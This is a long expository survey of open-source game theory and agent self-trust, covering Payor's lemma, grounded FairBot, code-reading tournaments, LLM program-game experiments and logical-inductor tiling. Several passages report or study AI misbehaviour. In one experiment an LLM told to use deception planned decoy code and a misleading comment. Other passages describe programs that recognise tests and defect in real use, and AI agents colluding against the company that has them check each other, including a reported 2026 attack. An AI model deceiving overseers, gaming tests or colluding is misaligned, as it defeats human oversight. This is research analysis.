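Most of the interest in Payor's lemma comes from the hope that it will survive the change from proof to probability. Write Bel(x) for "x has a probability above *c*", where *c* is a fixed threshold such as 90%. Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* makes two assumptions about the theory in which the agents reason:

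- If it proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence has probability 1.
- If it proves "if *a* then *b*", it also proves that *b* is at least as probable as *a*.

Each line of the proof still holds with Bel in place of □. No probability is lost at line 2, where Löb's proof would lose some. Line 1 is a theorem, so it has probability 1. "Bel(x) → x" is true whenever x is, so if x has a probability of 92%, "Bel(x) → x" has a probability of at least 92%.

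The lemma also rules out mutual defection between agents that follow the new rule. Each agent cooperates if it assigns a probability above 90% to the statement "if we thought it more than 90% likely that we would both cooperate, we would". Suppose both assign mutual cooperation a probability of 1%. They know this, so they know the statement's "if" clause is false and are certain that the whole statement is true. Both therefore cooperate under the rule, which contradicts their 1% estimate.

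The rule can still lead to cooperation when agents follow it imperfectly. A commenter on a later post considered three agents that each cooperate only with a certain probability once their condition is met. If that probability is at least 90% for each agent, all three cooperate with a probability of at least 70%. Demski replied that this result shows only that the agents assign a high probability to cooperation, so one should expect them to cooperate only if their estimates are good.

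Demski wasn't sure that his assumptions were reasonable. They are consistent, but only in the sense that giving every sentence probability 1, even contradictions, satisfies them. To exclude that, he would add that any sentence the theory refutes has probability 0, and that probabilities add up in the usual way. Sentences such as "this sentence has a probability below 0.5" could then cause a contradiction, and he hadn't shown that they don't. He conjectured that some version of the lemma would hold for many approaches to self-referential probability, but called his theorem very limited evidence for that.

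In *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, Kumar (2023) tried to supply the missing consistency proof. He used the probability assignments that Christiano et al. (2013) had shown to exist, which let an agent know its own probabilities up to an arbitrarily small error. He assumed that a sentence has probability 1 if and only if the theory proves it.

Demski objected that this assumption is false, and gave the sentence L, "the probability of L is less than 1", as a counterexample. If the probability of L were, say, 0.6, the agent would be certain that it was between 0.5 and 0.7. The agent would then be certain of L, so the probability would be 1, not 0.6. The same goes for any other value below 1, so L has probability 1. But that makes L false, so a sound theory can't prove L. Kumar later added a note calling his framing of the post "somewhat confused", though he stood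 by some of its core intuitions.

### Would it work for real agents?

Even if the assumptions are consistent, agents with limited computing time don't satisfy them. Demski's two assumptions amount to logical omniscience. An agent that hasn't yet found a theorem violates the first, and so does a logical inductor on most days for most theorems. Kumar acknowledges that no program can compute the probabilities he uses. The lemma therefore doesn't yet apply to an agent that is uncertain because it lacks the time to finish a calculation, although probabilities were introduced to handle such agents.

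The strategy itself also fails when an agent that follows the probabilistic rule meets DefectBot. DefectBot never cooperates, so "we both cooperate" has probability 0. The agent knows that 0 is below 90%, so it is certain of "if we thought it more than 90% likely that we would both cooperate, we would". It therefore cooperates and gets nothing, while DefectBot gets three points. This contradicts Kumar's description of the strategy as one of cooperating only if there are no defectors.

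The proof-based version avoids this problem because PA can't prove that there is no proof of cooperation. Agents that reason with probabilities, however, usually know when they think something is unlikely. Requiring the agent to also think the opponent will probably cooperate would protect it from DefectBot, but two pessimistic agents would then both defect, and their pessimism would be correct. The same feature of the original rule that excluded mutual defection also made it exploitable. Some other rule based on the lemma may avoid both problems, but neither Demski nor Kumar gives one.

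In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), a call for people to join his work on tiling, Demski wrote that Payor's lemma "offers new hope" of making Löb-style cooperation more robust. In the discussion, he said he had lost interest in Löb's theorem as a way to make agents trust their successors. He still expected similar reasoning to matter for cooperation, and was optimistic that Payor's lemma could replace Löb's theorem there.

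In 2025, Demski described a problem with agents that search for the action with the best provable consequences, rather than for one particular proof about cooperation. Whether such agents cooperate can depend on whether they use PA or PA+1, even if each is nearly certain that both systems are sound. Two plain FairBots tolerate that difference, but they are built for a game in which someone has already labelled one action "cooperate". Demski wants a general method that works across many decision problems and degrades gracefully when agents are uncertain. He thought Payor's lemma was much better suited to this than Löb's theorem, but didn't yet know how to derive such a method from it. As of May 2026, *Payor's Lemma*, an entry in an online wiki, still described the probabilistic version as a possibility.

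### Running the opponent's code

Simulation avoids both proofs and probabilities over unproved statements, but two programs that simulate each other need a way to stop. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2019) solved this with a simple program known as the ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the resulting action.

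Suppose two copies meet and ε is 0.1. With probability 0.9, the first copy simulates the second. The simulated copy draws its own random number and, with probability 0.9, simulates the first, and so on. If the sixth program in the chain is the first not to start a simulation, it returns "cooperate". The fifth then returns the same answer, as does the fourth, and so on up to the first, which cooperates in the real game.

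The chance that the chain is still going after *n* programs is (1 − ε)^*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so the program halts with probability 1. Every chain ends in "cooperate", and each program above returns the same answer, so two copies always cooperate. The average length of the chain is 1/ε programs. When ε is 0.1, the average is ten programs, and the chain is longer than 28 programs about one time in twenty.

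A larger ε saves computation but rewards defectors more. DefectBot gets three points whenever the grounded FairBot cooperates blindly and one point otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε. A cooperator gets two points, so ε must be at most one half to deter a defector. This is the reliability condition again, with *x* equal to 1 and *y* equal to ε. Oesterheld's limit is two thirds because his payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 make exploitation relatively less attractive.

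Randomizing between cooperation and defection doesn't help a defector either. If a program cooperates with probability *z*, the grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*z*, and the program earns 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*z* on average. When ε is below one half, these average earnings rise with *z* and reach their maximum of two points when the program always cooperates.

Oesterheld compares the grounded FairBot to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The program's levels of simulation take the place of rounds. He extends the method to other two-player games by turning strategies for repeated play into programs that play once, and proves that these programs inherit properties of the original strategies.

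### What simulation needs instead of proof

Above all, the grounded FairBot needs an opponent that it can run in a feasible amount of time. It cannot determine the move of the opponent that searches 2^80 cases before answering, even if a one-page proof shows that the search will find no hit. Like FairBot, it would need a time limit and a policy for opponents that exceed it. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also lists potentially long run times as a weakness of the program.

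The grounded FairBot also needs its simulated opponent to behave like the real one. The program game guarantees this, because each program receives only the other's source code and can't tell whether it is being simulated. Software that can check a clock or a network connection might be able to tell, and could then cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game, for an average of three points. The random numbers must also be secret, since an opponent with access to them could predict when the grounded FairBot was going to cooperate regardless.

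An advantage of simulation is that it works on opponents that nobody can reason about. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Running the network, however, is usually routine.

The protection against exploitation is only approximate. With ε at 0.1, the grounded FairBot averages 0.9 points against DefectBot, whereas FairBot would get 1. Reducing ε to 0.01 cuts the loss to 0.01 points but lengthens the average chain to 100 programs. The grounded FairBot also always cooperates with CooperateBot, so it forgoes the extra point that PrudentBot was designed to take.

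Halting is much harder to ensure with a third player. Suppose each of three programs cooperates outright with probability 0.1, and otherwise simulates both of the others and cooperates if they do. Each program starts 1.8 further simulations on average, so the number of simulations tends to grow from level to level, and the process halts with a probability of only one in nine. If all the programs at each level shared the same random number, they would all stop together, and the process would be certain to halt.

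Shared random numbers also affect which outcomes are possible. A folk theorem is a result about which payoffs players can reach in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved one for programs that compare source code, and it covers a very wide range of outcomes. Cooper and colleagues proved one for simulation-based programs that share a source of random numbers. They also showed that without a shared source, no simulation-based programs can match Tennenholtz's result, though their own programs still reach many more equilibria than Oesterheld's.

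Oesterheld argues that simulation takes less computation than proof. Critch and colleagues reply that a verifier can be more efficient if it first tries hypotheses that would end the loop of programs reasoning about each other. Both can be right, depending on the opponent. Simulation takes a predictable amount of computation against programs that run quickly, whereas a proof search is fast only if its designers anticipated the kind of proof it would need.

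### Do the different programs cooperate with each other?

A program based on simulation may play against one based on proof. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the two approaches are compatible, since FairBot, which uses proof, and the grounded FairBot, which uses simulation, cooperate with each other.

1. □S → F, because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of S.
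2. F → S, because the grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
3. □S → S, from lines 1 and 2.
4. S, by Löb's theorem.

FairBot finds the proof of S and cooperates, so the grounded FairBot also cooperates. The proof in PA has to cover a program that uses random numbers, so Oesterheld treats those numbers as part of the program's input and proves the claim for each case.

CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against the grounded FairBot, the proof is immediate and doesn't need Löb's theorem, because the grounded FairBot's code makes that conditional true. CUPOD, which Oesterheld's note doesn't cover, should also cooperate. It defects only if it proves that its opponent will defect, and a sound system can't prove this about the grounded FairBot, which always has some chance of cooperating.

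The original PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that provably defect against DefectBot. The grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so the original PrudentBot defects against it and averages 1.2 points when ε is 0.1. Oesterheld's modified version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, the modified PrudentBot and the grounded FairBot cooperate. For example, when ε is 0.1, the modified PrudentBot cooperates if θ is 0.9 but defects if θ is 0.95.

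With that change, any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the grounded FairBot cooperate, and every such pair is a program equilibrium if ε is small enough. The players don't have to agree beforehand on which one to use. CliqueBot remains incompatible with all of them because it defects against anything but an exact copy of itself.

These results assume that FairBot can search through all proofs. Oesterheld sets aside limits on proof length because they matter little for his purpose, but they do affect running time. When the grounded FairBot meets FairBot with a limit of *k* characters, it has to run FairBot's entire proof search before it can copy the answer. If FairBot tries strings in alphabetical order, neither program will finish in practice. The two can cooperate in practice only if FairBot finds its proof quickly.

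## Experiments with agents that read each other's code, 2013 to 2026

FairBot and the grounded FairBot cooperate partly because their designers knew the theory. In 2013 the organiser of an online Prisoner's Dilemma tournament invited readers of the forum LessWrong to write their own entries. Each entry was a Scheme program that took its opponent's source code as input and chose to cooperate or defect.

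The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, gave an example of a valid entry that tests the opponent's code against a specific program that always cooperates. The entry cooperates if the opponent cooperates in that test. Two copies of this entry cooperate without simulating each other endlessly, because the test program simulates nothing. But the test shows only how an opponent treats that one program, so an opponent could detect the program's text, cooperate with it and defect against everyone else.

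*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* describes a tournament with 21 entries, some quite intricate. The top three scored 39, 38 and 36 points. All three ignored the opponent's code and acted at random, with the winner biased towards defecting. Some other entries reacted to how an opponent's code was written instead of what it did, which led to mutual defection.

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, takes the result as evidence that the entries' attempts to analyse code failed. A simple calculation supports this. If an opponent simulates a random program once and copies the result, then with the payoffs used earlier, a program that cooperates 30% of the time averages 1.3 points, while one that always cooperates gets 2. Random programs would therefore do badly among opponents that could recognise and reward a cooperator. Still, this was a single contest with few entries, and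 luck affected the leaders' scores, so a second run might have ranked them differently.

A successor tournament in 2014 used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and its organisers built simulation into the programming language. An entry could run its opponent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the opponent's code could not interfere with the entry's own. Glass describes this as a response to the failed analysis of 2013. Entrants no longer had to prevent endless mutual simulation themselves or work out an opponent's behaviour from its source code.

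### Language models as readers

A large language model can read a program and predict what it will do without running it or proving anything about it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measured how well models do this, using 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library, averaging 76 lines each. The model had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to find the correct answers.

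Names and comments in code can reveal the answer, so the researchers also tested versions with no comments and with random strings in place of nearly all the names. The table shows the accuracy of some of the models. The first two are reasoning models, and the others were told to reason step by step before answering.

| Model | Original code | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
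| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Scrambling the names in the code made little difference to the strongest models, so they must have been following its logic. Reasoning before answering mattered much more. When Mistral Small had to answer immediately, its accuracy on the original code was 40.2%, worse than guessing. The models also did worse on the 85 programs that use random numbers.

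If an opponent predicted the player's action with 88% accuracy and copied it, the player would do better by cooperating, since the payoffs used earlier require only 75% accuracy. But the test scores may not carry over to a program game, for several reasons. If 70% of the programs cooperated throughout, a model could score 70% by always answering yes. The library programs also react to earlier moves, whereas an opponent in a program game reacts to the player's code. Finally, the question is about play against an opponent that always cooperates. PrudentBot would fail this test even though it cooperates with FairBot, while a program that cooperates only with unconditional cooperators would pass.

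A model's answer is therefore statistical evidence. Its strength depends on how often similar answers have been right for similar programs, and it doesn't rule out any particular behaviour. The library programs weren't written to mislead a language model, but an opponent's author could show many versions of a program to the same model and submit one that it misreads. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner didn't use formal verification, and they leave open whether programs written by language models could come with machine-checkable safety proofs.

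### Language models as authors

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had Kimi K2 write programs that played each other. A match had ten stages. At each stage, each player submitted a Python program, and the two programs played a ten-round game in which each could read the other's current source code. Before writing its next program, the model received the opponent's previous program and the history of play.

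The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a small grid and earn a point for each coin they collect, but taking a coin of the opponent's colour costs the opponent two points. The model played with one of three instructions: maximise its score, maximise its score cooperatively and without deception, or maximise its score using deception where that helped. Each pairing had ten independent runs.

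All three types did best against cooperative players. The other two types exploited the cooperative players, whose losses were moderate. Deceptive players didn't substantially outscore their opponents. According to another model, GPT-4o, which classified the programs' tactics, deceptive players tried exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints more than rarely, while cooperative players mostly wrote defences.

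In both games, the programs read the opponent's code during play most at the first stage, and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat. The model still adapted to its opponent between stages, and GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's earlier submissions. Much of the cooperation therefore resembles ordinary repeated play, in which players reward and punish past moves.

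In a separate experiment aimed more directly at cooperation through code, DeepSeek-V3 wrote ten pairs of programs with instructions to cooperate with opponents whose code was similar. Unlike CliqueBot, the programs didn't need an exact match. Over 20 rounds per pair, they cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated in 305 of 306 cases. But the instructions suggested tit for tat as a fallback when the code analysis was inconclusive. Since tit for tat also keeps cooperating after mutual cooperation, these numbers don't show how much the code analysis contributed to cooperation.

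In one Coin Game match, a deceptive player planned to hide what its program did. It had noticed that its opponent always headed for a coin by a fixed rule, so its program would simulate the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. To disguise this, the model planned to add a decoy function, describe the program in a comment as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic", and reuse the opponent's helper functions so that the code looked familiar. The finished program reuses the helper functions, but it has no decoy function or misleading comment and simulates the opponent's move openly.

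Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate a population in which the more successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, plain score-maximisers came to dominate from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the outcomes as approximate program equilibria, but the comparison covers only three instructions to one model, not every program a player could submit.

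### Strategies in plain English

Glass argues that if a player relies on a language model to summarise the opponent's code, the code itself is hardly needed. In his game, each strategy is a short document in English. One player, the dictator, receives 60 units and either shares them equally or keeps them all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides which choice the dictator's document requires.

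Each of the nine strategies played every strategy, including itself, in both roles, which made 81 decisions. A player who receives *v* units gets a payoff of ln(1 + *v*), so the first 30 units are worth much more than the next 30.

| Strategy | Rule as dictator | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Take from selfish strategies and from any that share with them | 59.0 |
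| Chivalry | Treat recipients as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | Share with strategies that reciprocate | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | Share with strategies that seem cooperative or kind | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | Share if copies of the recipient would share with each other | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | Share if the recipient's decisions depend on whom it faces | 52.9 |
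| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

When two copies of Mirror meet, the document is consistent with both of them sharing and with both of them taking. Two FairBots face the same apparent circularity, but Löb's theorem implies that they cooperate. For Mirror, the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, decided in favour of sharing. In a related case, it compared Mirror to tit for tat and reasoned that such strategies are cooperative by nature. Glass thinks Mirror's author probably intended the copies to share, but he attributes the outcome to the judge because the strategy doesn't guarantee it.

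To see how much the results depended on the judge, Glass had two other models repeat all 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the original judge on 79 (97.5%) and Claude Fable 5 on 78 (96.3%). The five disputed decisions all depended on how vague terms were interpreted. For instance, Cooperation coalition takes from "overly generous" strategies, and the models differed on whether Anti-exploiter and Universalizability are overly generous.

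A few disagreements can change the results substantially. One was over whether Chivalry should share with Conditional cooperator, and the majority answer was no. If it had been yes, with everything else unchanged, Conditional cooperator's score would have risen from 56.3 to 59.7, and it would have finished first instead of fourth. A share adds 3.43 to the recipient's score and subtracts only 0.68 from the dictator's, so a strategy loses about five times as much when a dictator wrongly takes from it as when it wrongly shares.

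High agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were right. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner could check a prediction by running the program, but Glass could check the judge only against other language models, which may share its leanings. A player in the game also can't lie, because the published document determines what the player does. Glass acknowledges that outside the game, an observer would have to investigate a system that might be adjusting its behaviour to look good to the observer.

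### Parameters in place of code

The visible description of a neural network is a long list of numbers, which may contain nothing that a proof or a reader can use. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies a very simple version in which each player chooses one number, θ₁ or θ₂, between −5 and 5. Player 1 cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), and player 2 with probability σ(θ₂ + γθ₁). The coupling γ controls how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number.

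Each player repeatedly changes its own number slightly in whichever direction raises its average payoff, without inferring anything about the other player. The formula determines how the opponent responds. Suppose both numbers start at 0, so each player cooperates half the time. If player 1 raises θ₁ by a small amount *h*, its probability of cooperating rises by *h*/4 and its opponent's by γ*h*/4.

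Todorov and colleagues use the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 in place of 3, 2, 1 and 0. At the starting point, player 1 loses 1.5 points for each unit increase in its own probability of cooperating and gains 3.5 for each unit increase in its opponent's. Raising θ₁ therefore benefits player 1 if 3.5γ > 1.5, or γ > 3/7. In simulations, players starting near 0 switched from defection to cooperation when γ was close to this value. With the earlier payoffs, the loss is 1 and the gain is 2, so γ must exceed 1/2, which is the reliability condition with γ in place of *x* − *y*.

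Even when small steps lead to cooperation, the result may not be an equilibrium. With γ at 0.7, both numbers rise to 5 and each player gets about 3 points. But if player 1 then jumped from 5 to −5, it would cooperate only 18% of the time while its opponent still cooperated 82% of the time, and player 1 would average about 3.9 points. The players never make this jump because they only try small changes. With γ at 1.5, no such jump would raise a player's average score.

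The formula also makes each player respond to the other, which is much of what FairBot's designers had to build. Todorov and colleagues tested players that could learn how strongly to respond. Those that started with a coupling of 1.5 learned to cooperate, but those that started with no response to either number didn't reliably do so. Gradual learning can therefore maintain a useful response to the opponent even when it can't reliably find one from scratch.

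### When only part of a program is visible

Duclaux and colleagues study players that have partial knowledge of each other's programs. Each program receives a list of programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each. Their version of FairBot cooperates if enough of the probability falls on programs that provably cooperate with it when they know exactly whom they face. Suppose the threshold is 70%, and the list gives 80% to another FairBot of this kind and 20% to DefectBot. FairBot cooperates, and it gets nothing if the opponent turns out to be DefectBot, even though its proof that the other FairBot would cooperate is valid.

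Cooperation depends on what a player can change without the opponent noticing. Suppose that for every program a player might submit, there is another that looks the same to the opponent but takes whichever action the player prefers. If both players were cooperating, either could switch to a lookalike that defects. The opponent would still cooperate, so the player who switched would get three points instead of two. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when both players have such lookalikes, pure program equilibria lead to exactly the same outcomes as pure equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

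In black-box testing, an observer sees how a program behaves on certain inputs but not its code. If a program can recognise the tests, another program could behave the same way on all of them and defect in real use, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't tell the two apart. The observer needs tests that the program can't distinguish from real use.

For comparison, they studied a set of eight programs with full transparency. In some equilibria the players always cooperate, in others they always defect, and in one they cooperate with each other with probability 11/18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, players choose FairBot with probability at least 1/9. When they simulated populations in which successful programs spread, every population ended up cooperating under one assumption about the unsolved question of proof lengths, and 95.9% did under the opposite assumption.

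They then varied how much each program's information reduced uncertainty about its opponent's identity. More information increased both the highest level of cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and the level that populations reached, apart from narrow exceptions when information was scarce. This held at every threshold they tried, but they haven't proved it in general, because extra information also changes how programs behave.

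### Collusion

Cooperation between agents can be bad for the people who rely on them. Suppose a company has two AI agents check each other's work, and each can report the other's misconduct or stay silent. If both prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting, but each gains individually by reporting, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Staying silent counts as cooperation, so the company wants them to defect. Duclaux and colleagues worry about safety methods of this kind, including debates in which AI systems challenge each other's arguments.

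The result about lookalikes helps the company, because mutual silence isn't an equilibrium if each agent can report without the other foreseeing it. The company therefore has a reason to keep its agents from inspecting each other's code, though it might want to allow inspection when they trade with another firm's agents. But two copies of the same model already have a lot of information about each other, even if their code is hidden.

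Agents may also cooperate when it doesn't appear to benefit them. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that some of the OpenAI agents involved in the 2026 attack on the website Hugging Face ended their own runs to get information for others. A theorem about players who maximise their own payoffs offers little protection against such cooperation.

Levine warns that people may be unable to detect collusion between mutually transparent agents. He also describes work by Oesterheld and Conitzer on changing agents' incentives and available actions so that none of the people they represent ends up worse off. Their approach doesn't require anyone to predict how the agents will play.

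### Failing to predict and not wanting to cooperate

An agent may defect because it misread its opponent, or because it read the opponent correctly and still preferred to defect. One test is whether the agent would have acted differently had it known exactly what the opponent would do. FairBot would cooperate with a complicated cooperator if it had a proof that the opponent would cooperate, so its defection is a failure of prediction. PrudentBot can prove that CooperateBot will cooperate with it, but defects anyway because CooperateBot also cooperates with DefectBot.

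The 2013 results don't show how many defections were of each kind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments separate the two better. Their reading test measures only prediction. Their three types of player are the same model with different instructions, so differences in play come mainly from the players' goals.

In Glass's tournament, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry don't cooperate even though each reads the other correctly. Both take from Selfish and share with Mirror. But Cooperation coalition takes from Generous, because Generous rewards selfish strategies, and Chivalry takes from any strategy that would take from Generous. They therefore take from each other, and each gets 4.11 from the two rounds instead of a possible 6.87. The three judges agreed on these decisions, so a better reader wouldn't have helped.

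A less exact reading of a rule can even lead to more cooperation. Conditional cooperator also takes from Generous, so Chivalry's rule, applied literally, requires Chivalry to take from Conditional cooperator. The judge that disagreed with the majority had Chivalry share instead.

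## Trusting a successor without proof, 2018 to 2026

Agents that reason with probabilities avoid the Löbian obstacle, but they might still change their own way of choosing if they had the chance. A theorem from 2018 gives a partial guarantee against this for logical inductors. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski calls it a limited result and credits it to "Sam", presumably Sam Eisenstat, another researcher on logical induction. Alex Appel, who posts online as Diffractor, wrote up the proof and the obstacles it exposes.

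### What the agent compares

The agent takes action 0 or 1 on every turn, forever. It could be a furnace controller that sets the fuel low (0) or high (1). A computable formula U gives every infinite sequence of actions a score between 0 and 1. Early actions determine most of the score, for example because each turn counts half as much as the one before.

Let *h* be the list of actions so far, and let A stand for whatever actions the agent itself will choose later. Eₜ is the agent's expected value on turn *t*, which it gets from the prices of a logical inductor. The decision rule is:

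Take action 0 if Eₜ(U(*h*, 0, A)) ≥ Eₜ(U(*h*, 1, A)). Otherwise take action 1.

The theorem compares two plans. The agent can go on choosing for itself, or it can follow some other rule, B, for a few turns and then go back to choosing for itself. Later turns have less and less effect on U, so after enough turns any two plans have almost the same score. To keep the comparison from becoming trivial, the proof rescales the utility. Let δ(*t*) be an upper limit on how much the actions from turn *t* onwards can change the score. The rescaled utility of a plan is in effect

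1/2 + (score of the plan − score of what the agent will actually do) / 2δ(*t*).

This always lies between 0 and 1, and a plan that does as well as the agent's actual course gets 0.5. If the remaining turns can change the score by at most 0.001, a plan that gains 0.0004 gets 0.7.

The conclusion is that, for any efficiently computable rule B and a fixed number of turns, any advantage the agent expects from following B over choosing for itself shrinks to zero as *t* grows, even on the rescaled measure.

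The proof's main assumption is that, in the limit, "I take an action" has the same expected utility as the specific action the agent is about to take. If the controller is about to set the fuel low and expects 0.7 from a low setting, it must also expect about 0.7 from "I do whatever I decide". This must also hold for imagined histories in which other actions replace the agent's most recent ones. If ten recent actions can vary, the assumption covers 2^10 = 1,024 approximate equalities, and an efficiently computable function must bound how slowly they converge.

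### One turn, then two

For a single turn, the argument has three steps.

1. "I choose now" is worth the same as the specific action the agent is about to choose, by the main assumption.
2. That action is worth at least as much as the specific action B would take, by the decision rule.
3. B's specific action is worth the same as "B chooses now", because the agent can compute what B does and its prices come to treat the two descriptions alike.

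Suppose the agent considers following B on both Monday and Tuesday. We know from the one-turn argument that following B on Monday alone is no improvement, so we only need to show that adding Tuesday doesn't help.

1. Monday's expected value for "B on Monday, then me" matches what Monday's agent expects Tuesday's expected value to be. Logical inductors have this property in the limit.
2. Tuesday's agent considers the history in which B chose on Monday. By the main assumption, it values "I choose now" the same as the specific action it would choose after that history.
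3. By the decision rule, it values that action at least as highly as B's.
4. Tuesday's agent therefore values "B on Monday, then me" at least as highly as "B on both days, then me". Monday's agent expects this and has the same preference.

The same argument extends to Wednesday, and so on up to the fixed number of turns. One step relies on a trader being able to profit if certain prices converge too slowly, and Appel had not checked this rigorously.

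### What the proof leaves out

The agent must be able to work out B's actions in advance. "Set the fuel high on even-numbered turns" is a suitable rule. A rule that depends on a thermometer reading generally isn't, since the agent would have to simulate the furnace to predict B's actions. The theorem also excludes rules that depend on the agent's own future prices, which the agent doesn't know yet. It therefore doesn't cover the hard part of the problem, a successor as powerful as the agent.

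Logical inductors are also unreliable at evaluating actions they never take, because they get no feedback on them. Rewriting one's own source code is usually such an action. The theorem avoids part of this problem by assuming the agent has the formula U, so the agent can go back to an earlier turn, substitute the action it didn't take, and calculate the score.

This works badly when something in the environment predicts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars. If the agent recalculates with a different action and the same prediction, as in causal decision theory, taking both boxes always earns a thousand dollars more. So the agent learns to take both, and an accurate predictor leaves the closed box empty.

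The agent could instead estimate what usually happens when it takes a given sequence of actions. But a sequence of 20 actions may have a probability of about one in a million. The estimate then divides one tiny number by another, and an error of one in ten million in the numerator changes the answer by about 0.1.

The theorem also depends on the agent's memory. The proof gives traders the full list of past actions because they might otherwise never find the sentences that describe the agent's real situation. Suppose an agent remembers only its last three actions, thinks of the earlier ones as "whatever I did", and is considering following B for five days. By the fifth day, the agent will have forgotten that B chose on the first day and will assume that it made that choice itself. Its later self is then judging a different history, so the agent can't use that judgment to decide whether to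 follow B today.

Some environments punish a particular algorithm. Suppose the environment simulates the agent, gives it nothing for the action it takes, and would have rewarded the other action. The agent learns to expect 0 from "I take an action". But it can't predict its own choice, so it gives each specific action an expected value of about one half, which violates the main assumption. If the environment will go on simulating the old code after a rewrite, the agent has a good reason to rewrite itself, so a tiling theorem has to exclude such cases.

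### The swimmer and the receding island

The limit to a fixed number of turns matters. For example, someone on a beach might want to swim to a distant island that keeps receding, and be confident that anyone who kept swimming would get there. They may still stay on land, which they like less, because they don't fully trust themselves at every stroke to keep swimming rather than decide, for some unknown reason, to drown.

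A swimmer who is 99.9% sure of each stroke has a 37% chance of making 1,000 strokes in a row, and less than one chance in 20,000 of making 10,000. Practice may not help if the island the swimmer is trying to reach gets farther away as the swimmer improves. If on day *t* the island is *t* strokes away and the doubt about each stroke is 1/*t*, the chance of reaching it stays near 37% as *t* grows.

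In the theorem, "just keep swimming" is the rule B, and the receding island is a plan that gets longer as time passes. The proof establishes trust one turn at a time, and each step holds only approximately. If each error shrinks to zero, the total of a fixed number of errors also shrinks to zero, but the total of a growing number may not. The agent could then prefer a simple rule to its own judgement over a long period, even though it trusts its judgement over any short one.

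### Copying a rival's move

Appel tried to remove some of these restrictions in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (2018). On each turn, the agent now picks an action and also a program to take over on the next turn. It chooses the pair with the highest expected utility, given that it takes that action. The argument is that an agent which starts as an expected-utility maximiser will always hand over to another one, provided that it breaks ties in favour of doing so and four conditions hold on every turn:

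- "I take an action" has the same expected utility as the specific action taken.
- The environment is fair, so an action's value doesn't depend on which kind of agent took it.
- The agent knows what move each rival program would make next, so it can copy that move.
- Today's agent trusts the expected values that its successor will have after learning what today's agent did.

Appel uses an environment that rewards a "hamster dance" to explain why an agent needs to copy. The agent isn't sure of the steps, but a rival program can perform them. If the agent can't tell what the rival would do next, it may gain by turning itself into the rival, even though the environment is fair. An agent that can tell the rival's next move can instead make the same move and keep its own way of deciding.

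This improves on the earlier theorem because the parent doesn't need to predict the rival's moves far ahead. Its successor only needs to know each move when the time comes. But the successor must still be able to run the rival, so it has to be more powerful than the rival.

The proof also requires the agent to always take the action that looks best, which rules out random experiments. Without experiments, the agent has no reliable estimates for actions it never takes, and Appel didn't resolve this conflict. The argument also uses exact equalities, which logical inductors reach only in the limit. A commenter pointed out that a logical inductor may never become certain of a true statement. Appel replied that the proof requires certainty only about facts the agent learns on the same turn, but later became less confident in the fourth condition.

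### An agent that doesn't want to rewrite itself

Demski and colleagues took a different approach in 2025. Their agent has ordinary coherent probabilities and uses updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation.

Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the agent has seen heads, paying just loses it $10. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. An agent that expected to refuse would therefore want to rewrite its code before the toss so that it would pay. A UDT agent pays anyway, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself.

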